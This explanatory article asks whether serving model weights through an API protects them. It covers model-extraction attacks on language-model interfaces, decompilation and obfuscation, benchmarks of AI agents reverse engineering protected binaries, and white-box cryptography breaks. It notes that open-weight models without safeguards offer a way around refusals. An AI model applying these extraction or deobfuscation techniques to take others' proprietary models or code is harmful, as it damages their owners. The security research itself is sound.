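# Does keeping model weights behind an interface protect them from reverse engineering?

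## What does an interface hide, and what would count as reverse engineering it?

Reverse engineering means finding out how a finished product works by examining it, without the designer's plans. Programmers routinely do this to software by translating a program's machine instructions back into readable source code (decompilation) and studying the result. Companies that sell access to large AI models have mostly avoided giving buyers anything they could take apart this way. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use an interface, or API (application programming interface), to send text over the internet to a model on servers the company controls and to receive text back.

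The model behind the interface is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard form. Each layer takes a list of numbers $a$, multiplies it by a matrix $A$, adds a second list $B$, and applies a fixed function $g$, which gives $g(Aa + B)$. Often $g$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $A$ and $B$ are the model's weights, or parameters. A training program starts them at arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them all so that the outputs fit the training examples a little better each time. The architecture (how many layers, how wide, which $g$) fixes the order of the arithmetic and the weights supply the numbers, so anyone who has both can run the model on a big enough computer. A closed-weight model is one whose developer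 does not publish the weights, so outsiders can use it only through an interface.

Developers give two reasons for the secrecy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which cites "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Training is expensive, and attackers do better against a model when they know more about it.

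### One request, from prompt to answer

OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* includes the sample request "What is the capital of France?" Server software called the tokenizer first cuts this question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to Carlini and colleagues, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. Users learn how many tokens the question contained because they are billed by the token, but they know where the cuts fall only if the provider has published the tokenizer.

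The network then turns the tokens into a hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers that encodes whatever the model will use to choose the next token. The number $h$ is the model's width, which is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA family. Nearly all of the computation happens at this stage, but the user sees none of it and often does not know $h$.

From the hidden state the model computes logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, by multiplying with one last matrix $\mathbf{W}$. In the smallest LLaMA model $\mathbf{W}$ has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million weights out of seven billion. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Carlini and colleagues write the whole calculation in one line, with $p$ for the prompt and $g_\theta(p)$ for the hidden state:

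$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W} \cdot g_\theta(p))$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, so someone who sees the probabilities can work out the logits only up to a constant added to all of them.

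How much of this the user sees varies by provider and by year. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned the complete list of logits. Several returned log probabilities ("logprobs") for a few top tokens and let the user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. OpenAI accepted adjustments between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. OpenAI and Google have since restricted these features because of an attack that used them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that several GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but that GPT-5.1 still returned some logprobs.

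These 32,000 scores all derive from the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state, so they cannot vary freely. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that every list of logits a model can produce lies in one $h$-dimensional slice of the space of possible lists, and that the position of this slice depends on $\mathbf{W}$. The scores therefore reveal far more about $\mathbf{W}$ than plain text does.

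Finally, the server draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token until the answer is complete. The user sees the drawn tokens, so a single answer of "Paris" does not show whether "Paris" had a 67% or a 99.9% chance, though the user could estimate the chance by asking a thousand times and counting.

Before answering, current models work through the problem in an intermediate text, which they generate token by token in the same loop. The provider withholds most of this reasoning. For the question about France, the response in OpenAI's sample contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", an empty list where logprobs could appear, and a short summary of how the model decided to answer briefly. In a second sample from the guide, the model received 75 tokens and generated 1,186, of which 1,024 were reasoning.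 The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read at most the 162 that were not reasoning.

A service that keeps its weights private can still send users something valuable, the model's reasoning, in encrypted form. OpenAI's newer guide, for GPT-6.2 Astra, explains that responses can include encrypted reasoning tokens, which the user sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Claude models. Users get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. No setting returns the raw text, and on several models a request to write out the internal reasoning may lead to a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

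### Three ways to withhold a program's workings

Software makers faced the same choice long before language models. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) illustrates it with Alice, a small developer who wants to sell a program online, and Bob, a rival who wants her key algorithms.

Alice can obfuscate the program before she ships it. An obfuscator rewrites the code so that it behaves the same for the user but is harder to understand, for instance by scrambling variable names or adding pointless branches. Bob still has the complete program, and Collberg and colleagues concede that with enough time and determination he will always extract its algorithms. Researchers in the field still accept this. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, writes that attackers who control the machine can run the program under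 a debugger or an emulator and watch its internal state, and can always succeed given time and resources. Obfuscation is successful if it makes the attack cost more than the attacker earns from it.

She can instead ship the program encrypted, or in some other form that computers can run but people are not supposed to read. Compiled Java programs are distributed this way, but they are poorly protected because Java bytecode retains nearly everything in the original source. Collberg and colleagues pointed out that a computer must decrypt encrypted code before running it. Bob can therefore intercept the decrypted version unless decryption and execution both take place inside protected hardware, now called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

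Alice can also keep the program on her own server and sell its services. Collberg and colleagues call this the most secure approach, because Bob never gets the program. They still recommended obfuscation, mainly because the networks of 1997 made remote programs slow. As a compromise, they suggested keeping the valuable part of the program on Alice's server and running the rest on Bob's machine. But large language models need hardware that few customers own, so most of them would run on a server anyway.

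### What there is to protect

Bob had to understand Alice's secret algorithm to profit from it, but stolen weights run just as well for a thief who doesn't understand how they work. Researchers can also download openly published weights without learning how the model reaches its answers. People who talk about reverse engineering a closed model usually mean getting a working equivalent of all or part of it.

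A model's owner may want to keep several things secret, and can lose some of them without losing the rest. The first is the exact weights. The second is facts about the design, such as the width, the total number of weights and the tokenizer, which let a competitor estimate costs and copy choices that took the owner many experiments to make. The third is the model's behaviour, meaning how it answers any question someone might ask. The fourth is its hidden reasoning, which is valuable as a record of worked solutions. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates attacks that copy what a model does from attacks that reconstruct its parameters or architecture, and uses "model extraction" for both.

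Keeping a network's weights secret does not always stop an outsider from copying its behaviour exactly. For example, a very small network might have a single neuron, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight of 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second weight of 3. An outsider who knows this layout but not the weights sends in 1 and gets 6, then sends in −1 and gets 0, and concludes that the network computes $6 \cdot \max(0, x)$, which is correct for every input. Weights of 1 and 6, or 6 and 1, would produce the same answers, so no further query could tell the outsider which pair the owner has.

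Jagielski and colleagues show that nobody can recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from inputs and outputs alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, shuffle the neurons within a layer, or add a neuron that never contributes, all without changing the outputs. An attacker can at most recover one of the networks that behave identically, and this is what "parameter recovery" means. Someone copying a model may instead use distillation, which trains a new model, the student, on the answers of the original, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and weights unrelated to the teacher's.

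### How to tell whether an attack worked

The natural measure for attacks on the weights is parameter error, the distance between the recovered weights and the true ones after removing harmless differences. To score a recovered copy of $\mathbf{W}$, Carlini and colleagues look for the linear transformation that brings it closest to the real matrix and report the remaining root-mean-square difference. A randomly initialised matrix scores about 0.02, so a successful recovery must score far below that. Researchers need the true weights to calculate this error, so they can use it only on open models or with the owner's help.

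Another test compares the copy's outputs with the original's. Two networks are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) tested this on a billion inputs per network. In some cases the outputs matched to within $2^{-45}$ (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴) on all but a billionth of inputs, even though the paper's procedure for aligning the two sets of weights failed.

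Fidelity, a looser standard, is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same output. Task accuracy is the share on which the copy is right, whether or not it matches the original. If the original gets 90 of 100 exam questions right, a copy that reproduces all 100 answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a copy that gets every question right has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. An attacker who wants a cheap rival product needs accuracy, but one who wants to rehearse attacks on a private copy before trying them on the real service needs a copy that also makes the original's mistakes. High fidelity is hard to achieve. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which even an adversary with the full training data reached no more than 93.4%. Fidelity is harder to define for free-form text, since two good answers rarely match word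 for word. Zhao and colleagues list substitutes such as how closely the two models' benchmark results track each other and how well each model predicts the other's text.

Attackers also count their queries to work out what an attack costs. Most providers charge by the token and cap the rate of requests, so Carlini and colleagues count the tokens an attack uses separately from the time it takes. An attacker has to compare the total cost with that of building a model legitimately. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2019 figure of $61,000 for the hardware used in one training run of a 340-million-parameter Google model, and add that the experiments leading up to the final run often cost more than the run itself.

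Protection for software that the attacker already holds is usually measured by how long it takes to break. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) reports a trial in which the attackers failed to break a player for copy-protected media in the time they had, and described a significant delay on two other programs. The trial shows only that the player withstood one team for a limited time, but that may be all a seller needs if the next version is due soon. Time matters for models too, because a perfect copy of a model that its owner has already replaced is worth much less than a decent copy of the current one.

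### Two intuitions

Many engineers feel that a model cannot be decompiled if it is never shipped. A decompiler needs a file, and a customer who queries a model on a server sees only its outputs for the inputs they chose. Jagielski and colleagues support this view by describing networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. In the worst case, an attacker needs a number of queries exponential in the network's width to find an input with a nonzero output. Zhao and colleagues consider extraction a very serious threat, but they still call complete recovery of the parameters impractical for models with billions of them.

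Others are about as confident that any model that answers questions can be copied. A provider can switch off logprobs and encrypt the reasoning, but it can't withhold the answers it sells, and each one can serve as a training example for someone else's model. On this view, copying a model doesn't require access to its weights. Finlayson and colleagues separately warn that interfaces that return token probabilities expose unpublished details of a model's architecture, and so may give providers "a false sense of security".

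People who trust servers to protect a model are mostly thinking of its weights, while people who worry about copying are mostly thinking of its behaviour. The one-neuron network shows that both can be right about the same system. They do disagree about whether answers reveal parts of the weights, and about how closely a student can match its teacher using an affordable number of queries. If the match is close enough, it hardly matters to a rival where the original weights are.

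## How well has obfuscation protected software that users can hold in their hands?

Most programs reach their buyers in compiled form. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, tiny steps such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the program. The translation only has to preserve what the program does, so the compiler drops whatever the processor can run without. Here is a shop's pricing rule as a programmer might write it:

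```c
// Members get 10% off orders above 100 euros
int final_price(int price, int is_member) {
    if (is_member && price > 100)
        return price - price / 10;
    return price;
}
```

The compiler discards the comment. It also discards the names `price` and `is_member`, because the processor finds each number by its location. The types are lost too, so both arguments become patterns of 32 bits that could just as well be text or a memory address. The compiler turns the `if` into comparisons and jumps, and it often rewrites the arithmetic. Division is slow, so compilers usually replace a division by 10 with a multiplication by 1,717,986,919 and then drop the last 34 binary digits of the result. For a price of 250, this leaves 25. Before shipping the file, sellers usually strip it, which deletes the table of function names that programmers use for debugging.

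### How a decompiler works

A decompiler reverses this translation as far as possible. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents for this work, found that most studies rely on either the IDA Pro or Ghidra decompiler.

The decompiler first disassembles the file, turning its bytes into a list of instructions. One of them might be `mov eax, [ebx+4]`. This instruction takes the address in `ebx`, one of the processor's built-in storage slots, reads the number stored four bytes past that address, and copies it into another slot, `eax`.

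The decompiler then recovers the control flow. It cuts the list of instructions into blocks that always run from top to bottom and draws an arrow wherever one block can lead to another. An arrow back to an earlier block indicates a loop, and two paths that split and rejoin indicate an `if`. Within each block, it merges instructions, so that a load, an addition and a store become one line of arithmetic. It also recognizes common compiler patterns, which lets it turn the multiplication by 1,717,986,919 back into a division by 10.

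Type inference works from how the program uses each value. If the program treats a value as an address and reads the numbers 4, 8 and 12 bytes past it, the decompiler guesses that the address points to a record with several fields. Some of these guesses are wrong, because C lets programmers treat the same bytes as different types and because compilers reuse one storage slot for unrelated variables. Finally the decompiler writes everything out as source code:

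```c
int sub_401130(int a1, int a2) {
    if (a2 && a1 > 100)
        return a1 - a1 / 10;
    return a1;
}
```

The pricing rule survived intact. The decompiler named the function after its address and numbered the arguments because the stripped file contained no better names, so a reader has to work out from the rest of the program that `a1` is a price. No decompiler can recover the comment, and none is guaranteed to reproduce the original text, because many different source files compile to the same instructions.

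### Bytecode and minified scripts

Java and .NET programs reveal more. Their compilers produce bytecode, instructions for an imaginary processor that a runtime program on the user's machine imitates. The runtime uses the names of classes and methods to connect the parts of the program, so the file has to contain those names, along with the types of each method's arguments. A decompiled version of the pricing rule would still have the name `final_price`. Compiled Python files also retain the names of functions and variables. The main nuisance for an attacker is that Python's bytecode changes between versions, so a decompiler needs constant updating. One well-known decompiler, uncompyle6, supports versions only up to Python 3.8.

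Websites do not compile their JavaScript at all before sending it, because browsers accept source code. Many developers run it through a minifier, which deletes comments and spaces and shortens names:

```js
function f(p,m){return m&&p>100?p-p/10:p}
```

Developers minify code mainly to make downloads smaller. Any code editor can restore the line breaks, but not the original names. A developer who also publishes the source map, a debugging file that links the minified code to the original, may reveal the original code too. Developers who want real protection use an obfuscator, though some tools try to reverse the obfuscation. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, a 2025 evaluation, cites one called CASCADE, which Google built around a language model.

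### What language models added

Language models are trained on a lot of code, so they can infer the likely purpose of a function, such as applying a discount if it subtracts a tenth above some threshold. LLM4Decompile, from 2024, was an early attempt to use this ability for decompilation. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* describes two versions, one that translated disassembled code directly into source and one that cleaned up the output of the decompiler Ghidra. Agents now run the decompiler themselves and choose which functions to open.

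*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) compared nine such agents with people. The agents used IDA Pro to analyse two small programs, a server with a homemade network protocol and an encrypted file manager. For an earlier study, 48 people had analysed the same programs. GPT-5.1 graded each write-up against seven facts required for a full understanding, and it agreed with human graders on 94.5% of a sample.

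Doria and colleagues compared AI agents with the ten participants who had earned the most points per minute on each program. The participants averaged 6.7 points on the server and 5.5 on the file manager. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, a model with published weights, came within 0.2 points of those scores. The three models needed about 11 minutes per program, while the participants needed 75 minutes for the server and 47 for the file manager, even though they had been selected partly for speed. The other six agents did worse, and two of them scored zero on the server in every run.

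The same study helps show how much compilation hides from an agent, because Doria and colleagues also altered the tool to return the original source code instead of decompiled code. Across all nine models, scores rose by an average of 0.80 points on the server and 0.58 on the file manager. The gain for the three commercial models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a real benefit because it had only five runs per model, but GPT-5.5 Pro had little room to improve on the server, where it scored 6.8 out of 7 from decompiled code.

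Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work on commercial software. The researchers had the model reconstruct what they call plausible source code from stripped, closed-source programs. They then gave it both the reconstruction and the original file and asked it to find security holes, checking against the original where appropriate. They say it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and flaws in firmware that let them take full control of smartphones. None of the flaws had a public fix when Anthropic published the account in April 2026, so it withheld the details and posted cryptographic fingerprints of two of the reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that the reports existed. Anthropic gives no figure for how closely the reconstructed source code matched the original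 source code.

Larger programs are harder for agents to reverse engineer. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) suspected that agents often recognise a program from their training data instead of analysing it. The researchers therefore spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs. Three unprotected file compressors show the difference in difficulty. Each came in eight versions, compiled with different settings, and the agent had to write a program that could unpack the compressor's files.

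GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on every version of a new 1,100-line compressor, averaging no more than $1.60 and seven minutes. A variant of the public gzip program with about 200 changed lines was nearly as easy and cost under $3. The third compressor was both new and realistic in size. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved seven of its eight versions, at about $31 and an hour and a half each, and GPT-5.5 solved three. A large and unusual program therefore has some protection even without obfuscation.

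Very large programs are also too long for a model to read at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs against a limit of a million tokens. Depending on the group of programs, 1.9% to 39.1% were too long even when decompiled, and disassembled code took about twice as many tokens.

### How obfuscators make code harder to read

Obfuscation is meant to keep code hard to read even after decompilation. The 1997 taxonomy by Collberg and colleagues rates each technique by its potency (how much it confuses a human reader), resilience (how well it withstands an automatic deobfuscator), and cost (how much slower or larger it makes the program).

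Renaming replaces a name like `final_price` with something like `a`. It adds no overhead when the program runs. Collberg and colleagues called it one-way because the original names are gone and can't be calculated, but tools can still guess them. Spence and colleagues measured the effect of stripping the names from compiled programs, which is much the same as renaming. Scores fell by 50–71% for the four weakest models they tested and by 10–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models. GPT-6 Astra did as well without the names as with them.

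An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but a reader has to work out. For example, $a(a+1)$ is even for every whole number $a$, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The obfuscator can test whether the product is even, put the real code in the branch for even results, and fill the other branch with junk that never runs.

Control-flow flattening removes the nesting of loops and conditions. The obfuscator places every block of the function side by side inside one big loop, and a variable determines which block runs next. Here is the pricing rule after renaming, flattening and the addition of one opaque predicate:

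```c
int f(int a, int b) {
    int s = 3, r = a;
    while (1) switch (s) {
        case 3: s = b ? 7 : 1; break;
        case 7: s = a > 100 ? 4 : 1; break;
        case 4: r = a - a / 10;
                s = a * (a + 1) % 2 == 0 ? 1 : 9; break;
        case 9: r = r ^ 55; s = 3; break;
        case 1: return r;
    }
}
```

For a member's order of 250 euros, `s` goes from 3 to 7 to 4 to 1, and the function returns 225. Case 9 is junk code. A patient reader can untangle five cases, but obfuscators apply this technique to thousands of functions and combine it with others. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) shows a short sorting routine after three such transformations. The transformed routine has more than twenty variables and uses numbers like 1516223301 to select its blocks.

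Virtualization goes further and removes the function's original instructions. The obfuscator invents an instruction set and translates the function into a string of numbers, where 58 might mean "fetch the price" and 145 "compare with the number that follows". It then adds an interpreter to the program. The interpreter's dispatcher reads each number and passes control to a handler, a small piece of code that carries out that operation. Someone who decompiles the program sees only the interpreter, which would look the same whatever function it was running, because the pricing rule is now stored as data in the invented instruction set. Tigress, a publicly available obfuscator for C code, offers three styles of dispatcher, and two of them hide the central loop that would otherwise reveal the interpreter, according to *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation*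 (2026).

### How attackers undo it

Attackers usually analyze virtualized code by running it. *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* reports that most tools record a trace, a list of every instruction the processor executed and the values involved. Suppose an attacker runs the virtualized pricing rule for a member's order of 250. Most of the trace is the interpreter looking up its next instruction, which doesn't depend on the price. Deleting those lookups leaves a comparison with 100, a division by 10 and a subtraction, which together are the original rule for large orders.

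A single trace covers only the path that the program took, so the attacker needs another run with an order of 50 to see the other outcome. This is easy with two branches, but each independent branch can double the number of paths, so twenty can produce about a million.

Researchers have also tried to read virtualized code without running it. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) describes a small language model that labels the dispatcher, the handlers and the other parts of the interpreter with 99.8% accuracy. The labels show an analyst where to look, but the analyst still has to work out what the private instructions mean. According to the paper, virtualized programs are often too long for a standard language model's input.

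*OASIF* (2026) attempted the harder step on VMProtect, a commercial virtualizer. In its tests, one model described the protected code, and a second used that description and the original instructions to work out what the code did. The best pairs scored about 62%, but a pair with a weaker first model did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

Milder obfuscations vary widely in how much they hide. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* applied six kinds to 2,092 short programs, decompiled the results and measured how much their text overlapped with that of the decompiled originals. The overlap was 87% after instruction substitution, which replaces an operation with an equivalent one, and 33% after bogus control flow, which inserts fake branches and loops.

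The paper then tested how well language models could reverse the obfuscation. On bogus control flow, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised the overlap from 33% to 51%, while D810, a rule-based add-on for IDA Pro from 2021, reached 60%. DeepSeek-R1 also cut a standard estimate of reading effort by almost two thirds, but a score for similarity of meaning fell from 71% to 69%. By that measure, the cleaned-up code was no more faithful to the original than the obfuscated code. The score is a weak test because decompiled code doesn't run, so the researchers had to compare features of its text instead of its behavior. The models were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

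### Protected programs against current agents

Spence and colleagues ran the most demanding recent test. They built 44 protection techniques and combined them into eight packages. To their knowledge, more than half of the techniques have no public implementation. The agents had ordinary reverse-engineering tools and were limited to 500 steps and six hours. Every program came with six tasks that a grading program could check, such as unpacking six archives in an unknown format or triggering six hidden events in a game. The table compares three of the eight models. The scores are for programs compiled with the same settings, and the costs are averages over all programs, protected and unprotected, except firmware.

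| Model | Score out of 6, unprotected | Score out of 6, protected | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |

The other five models scored 0.33 or less on protected programs. Claude Fable 5.1 almost matched GPT-6 Astra on unprotected programs but lost nearly all of its score on protected ones, so a model's skill with plain compiled code is a poor guide to how well it will handle a protected version. GPT-6 Astra's score excludes the 40 of 128 protected programs for which it gave no gradable answer.

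OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also tested internally, without cybersecurity safeguards or spending limits. GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 83–91% of attempts on protected programs, depending on the protection package, and in 89% on unprotected ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 70–88% of attempts on protected programs and 85% on unprotected ones. Protection still lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, from 64% to 44–50%. Some of the researchers work at these companies and the programs are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on their own.

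The packages combine obfuscation with encryption and checks for debugging tools, and half also use keys from a licence server. The results therefore can't show how much protection flattening or virtualization would give alone, and they probably overstate it.

One defence aimed specifically at AI agents failed. Spence and colleagues made protected programs display a request not to reverse engineer them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the request as harmless in a single step of reasoning, and in one version it helped an agent find the code it was supposed to protect.

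### What the delay is worth

Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can perfectly hide the workings of every program, and practitioners rarely claim that theirs can. Spence and colleagues say they built their protections to make analysis take more effort.

Protection has become much weaker against anyone with the best model, judged by De Sutter's test of whether an attack still pays. At the prices in the table, getting six points with GPT-6 Astra costs about $13 on an unprotected program and $19 on a protected one. Almost every program worth protecting is worth at least the extra $6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost rises from about $39 to $134. That would still be a small expense for a competitor, but the model often fails to finish the job however much is spent. An attacker also has to recognise a correct answer without a grading program to confirm it, and even in the unrestricted runs,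 126 of GPT-6 Astra's 1,048 attempts fell short of full marks.

In Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they work mainly by making attacks tedious, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They were writing about defences against break-ins, but obfuscation has always worked by being tedious to undo.

Sellers can respond by changing the protection with every release, so that attackers have to start over. This has also become cheap. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a tool that uses an AI agent to rewrite JavaScript so that other agents have trouble finding its security holes. Developing the rewriting rules took about 433 hours of processing and $731. Rewriting a program then cost $1.94 on average and usually took about 12 minutes, compared with less than a minute for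 a conventional obfuscator. At these prices, a seller could afford to release a new version every week, but an attacker could also afford to spend $19 on a new attack each time.

For now, sellers also benefit from restrictions they don't control. GPT-6 Astra returned a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 programs in the public test, largely because its safeguards blocked the work. An attacker could switch to a model with published weights and run it without such safeguards, but those models are less capable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.08 points out of 6 on protected programs. Sellers can't count on that gap lasting, because Kimi K3, whose weights are public, already matches the best human analysts on small unprotected programs.

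Even perfect obfuscation would not stop someone from copying a program and running it. The obfuscated pricing rule gives the same answers as the original, so a rival who only wants a working copy can use the file without understanding it. The same is true of a model's weights. A seller who ships either one needs more than obfuscation to stop copies from running on other people's machines.

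## Does encrypting a program or a model keep it secret on the user's own device?

Encryption turns a file into bytes that look random to anyone without the key. This protects a program well while it is stored or sent over a network. But the buyer's machine has to decrypt the program before running it, as Collberg and colleagues noted, so it must also hold the key. A buyer who controls the machine can search for the key or the decrypted program.

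Sellers of software written in PHP, a language for websites, face this problem. An encoder compiles the PHP source to bytecode and encrypts it. The buyer installs a loader, an add-on that decrypts each file and passes the bytecode to the PHP engine. The engine is open source, so the buyer can build a version that saves the bytecode, then decompile it. To prevent this, some encoders execute part of the bytecode themselves, which is a form of virtualization and has the same weaknesses.

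Film studios had the same trouble with DVDs. The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted the films, and every licensed player contained a key to decrypt them. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a poorly protected software player and published DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The studios could not change the system without breaking the players people already owned. AACS, the successor to CSS for high-definition discs, therefore let the studios revoke a leaked key on future discs. Hobbyists searched the memory of software players while films were playing, and in February 2007 one of them found a key that worked for every disc released up to then. The studios revoked it, and by May hobbyists had published a replacement.

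### Hiding a key inside the code

If attackers find keys in memory, a designer might try to write a program that decrypts without ever having the key there. Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) proposed a way to do this for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*. They called the field white-box cryptography because it assumes an attacker who can see and change everything the program does.

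An attacker who controls the device can always use the program itself to decrypt things. Chow and colleagues argued that hiding the key is still useful, because the seller loses little if one customer keeps using one compromised machine but far more if that customer publishes a key that works for everybody.

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and the version that Chow and colleagues used puts each block through ten rounds. In each round it combines every byte $x$ of the block with a byte $k$ derived from the key, using the bitwise operation XOR (written ⊕), and passes the result through a fixed public scrambling table $S$. Chow and colleagues merged the two steps into one table with 256 entries:

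$$T(x) = S(x \oplus k)$$

The key byte no longer appears anywhere in the program, but this alone does not protect it. Since $T(0) = S(k)$, anyone can find $k$ by looking up which input gives that value in the public table for $S$.

The real protection comes from random codes. Consider a simpler table that adds a secret digit to its input and drops the tens. With the secret 3, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give 3, 4 and 5, so the first entry reveals the secret. Now suppose the designer replaces every output with another digit according to a random code. The entries might become 8, 1 and 6. Any other secret, paired with a suitable code, would produce exactly the same table, so the table alone says nothing about the secret. The next table in the program undoes the code before doing its own work. If $X$ and $Y$ are two consecutive steps and $F$, $G$ and $H$ are random codes, the program stores only the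 two expressions in brackets, and $G$ cancels out when they run one after the other:

$$(H \circ Y \circ G^{-1}) \circ (G \circ X \circ F^{-1}) = H \circ (Y \circ X) \circ F^{-1}$$

The safest version would put all of AES into a single table of about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. The practical design used many small tables totalling 770,048 bytes. Chow and colleagues conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists, and they suggested regular updates so that each version would only have to resist attack for a limited time.

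Two years later, researchers at France Télécom broke it. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, accepted that single tables reveal nothing and looked at the tables of a whole round together. Each output byte of a round depends on four input bytes. If the attacker holds three of them fixed and varies the fourth, the output is

$$y(x) = Q(\alpha \cdot T(P(x)) \oplus \beta)$$

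where $P$ and $Q$ are the secret codes on the way in and out, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ depends on the three fixed bytes. The attacker tries all 256 values of $x$ and writes down the results, then changes one of the fixed bytes and does it again. Only $\beta$ has changed. Running one list backwards and the other forwards therefore cancels $P$, $T$ and the key, and leaves a function that depends only on $Q$ and the change in $\beta$. With 256 such functions the attacker can work out most of $Q$, and ordinary linear equations supply the rest. Three consecutive rounds give the full 128-bit key. The attack takes fewer than $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, which an ordinary PC can do in minutes.

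Researchers proposed many repairs, and others broke them. In 2020, Goubin, Rivain and Wang stated in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* that attackers had broken every public white-box design. Companies that sold the technology relied on secret designs instead, so outsiders didn't know how good those were. The WhibOx contests let designers test such designs without explaining them. A designer uploads source code containing a hidden key, anonymously if they like, and anyone may try to extract the key.

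Goubin and colleagues report the results for 2017 and 2019, and WhibOx (2019) adds that no program from the first contest lasted more than 28 days. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) covers the third contest, which switched from AES to ECDSA, a method for signing messages. The figures for 2024 come from an encyclopedia article, *White box cryptography*.

| Contest | Target | Entries | Result |
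|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | All broken, 86% of them in less than a day |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | Three survived the contest, but Goubin and colleagues broke them afterwards |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | All broken within 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | All broken, the strongest after almost five days |

Attackers broke most of the 2017 entries with a method that requires no understanding of the code. The attacker runs the program on many inputs and records every value it reads or writes. The attacker then guesses one byte of the key, calculates what an intermediate value would be in each run if the guess were right, and checks whether any of the recorded values correlate with it. The key has 16 bytes, each with only 256 possible values, so a few thousand guesses are enough.

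The signature contest shows how an attacker's control over the machine can create new weaknesses. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number $k$, normally a random one. For a message with fingerprint $e$, the signature consists of a number $r$, which depends only on $k$, and

$$s = k^{-1}(e + rd) \bmod n$$

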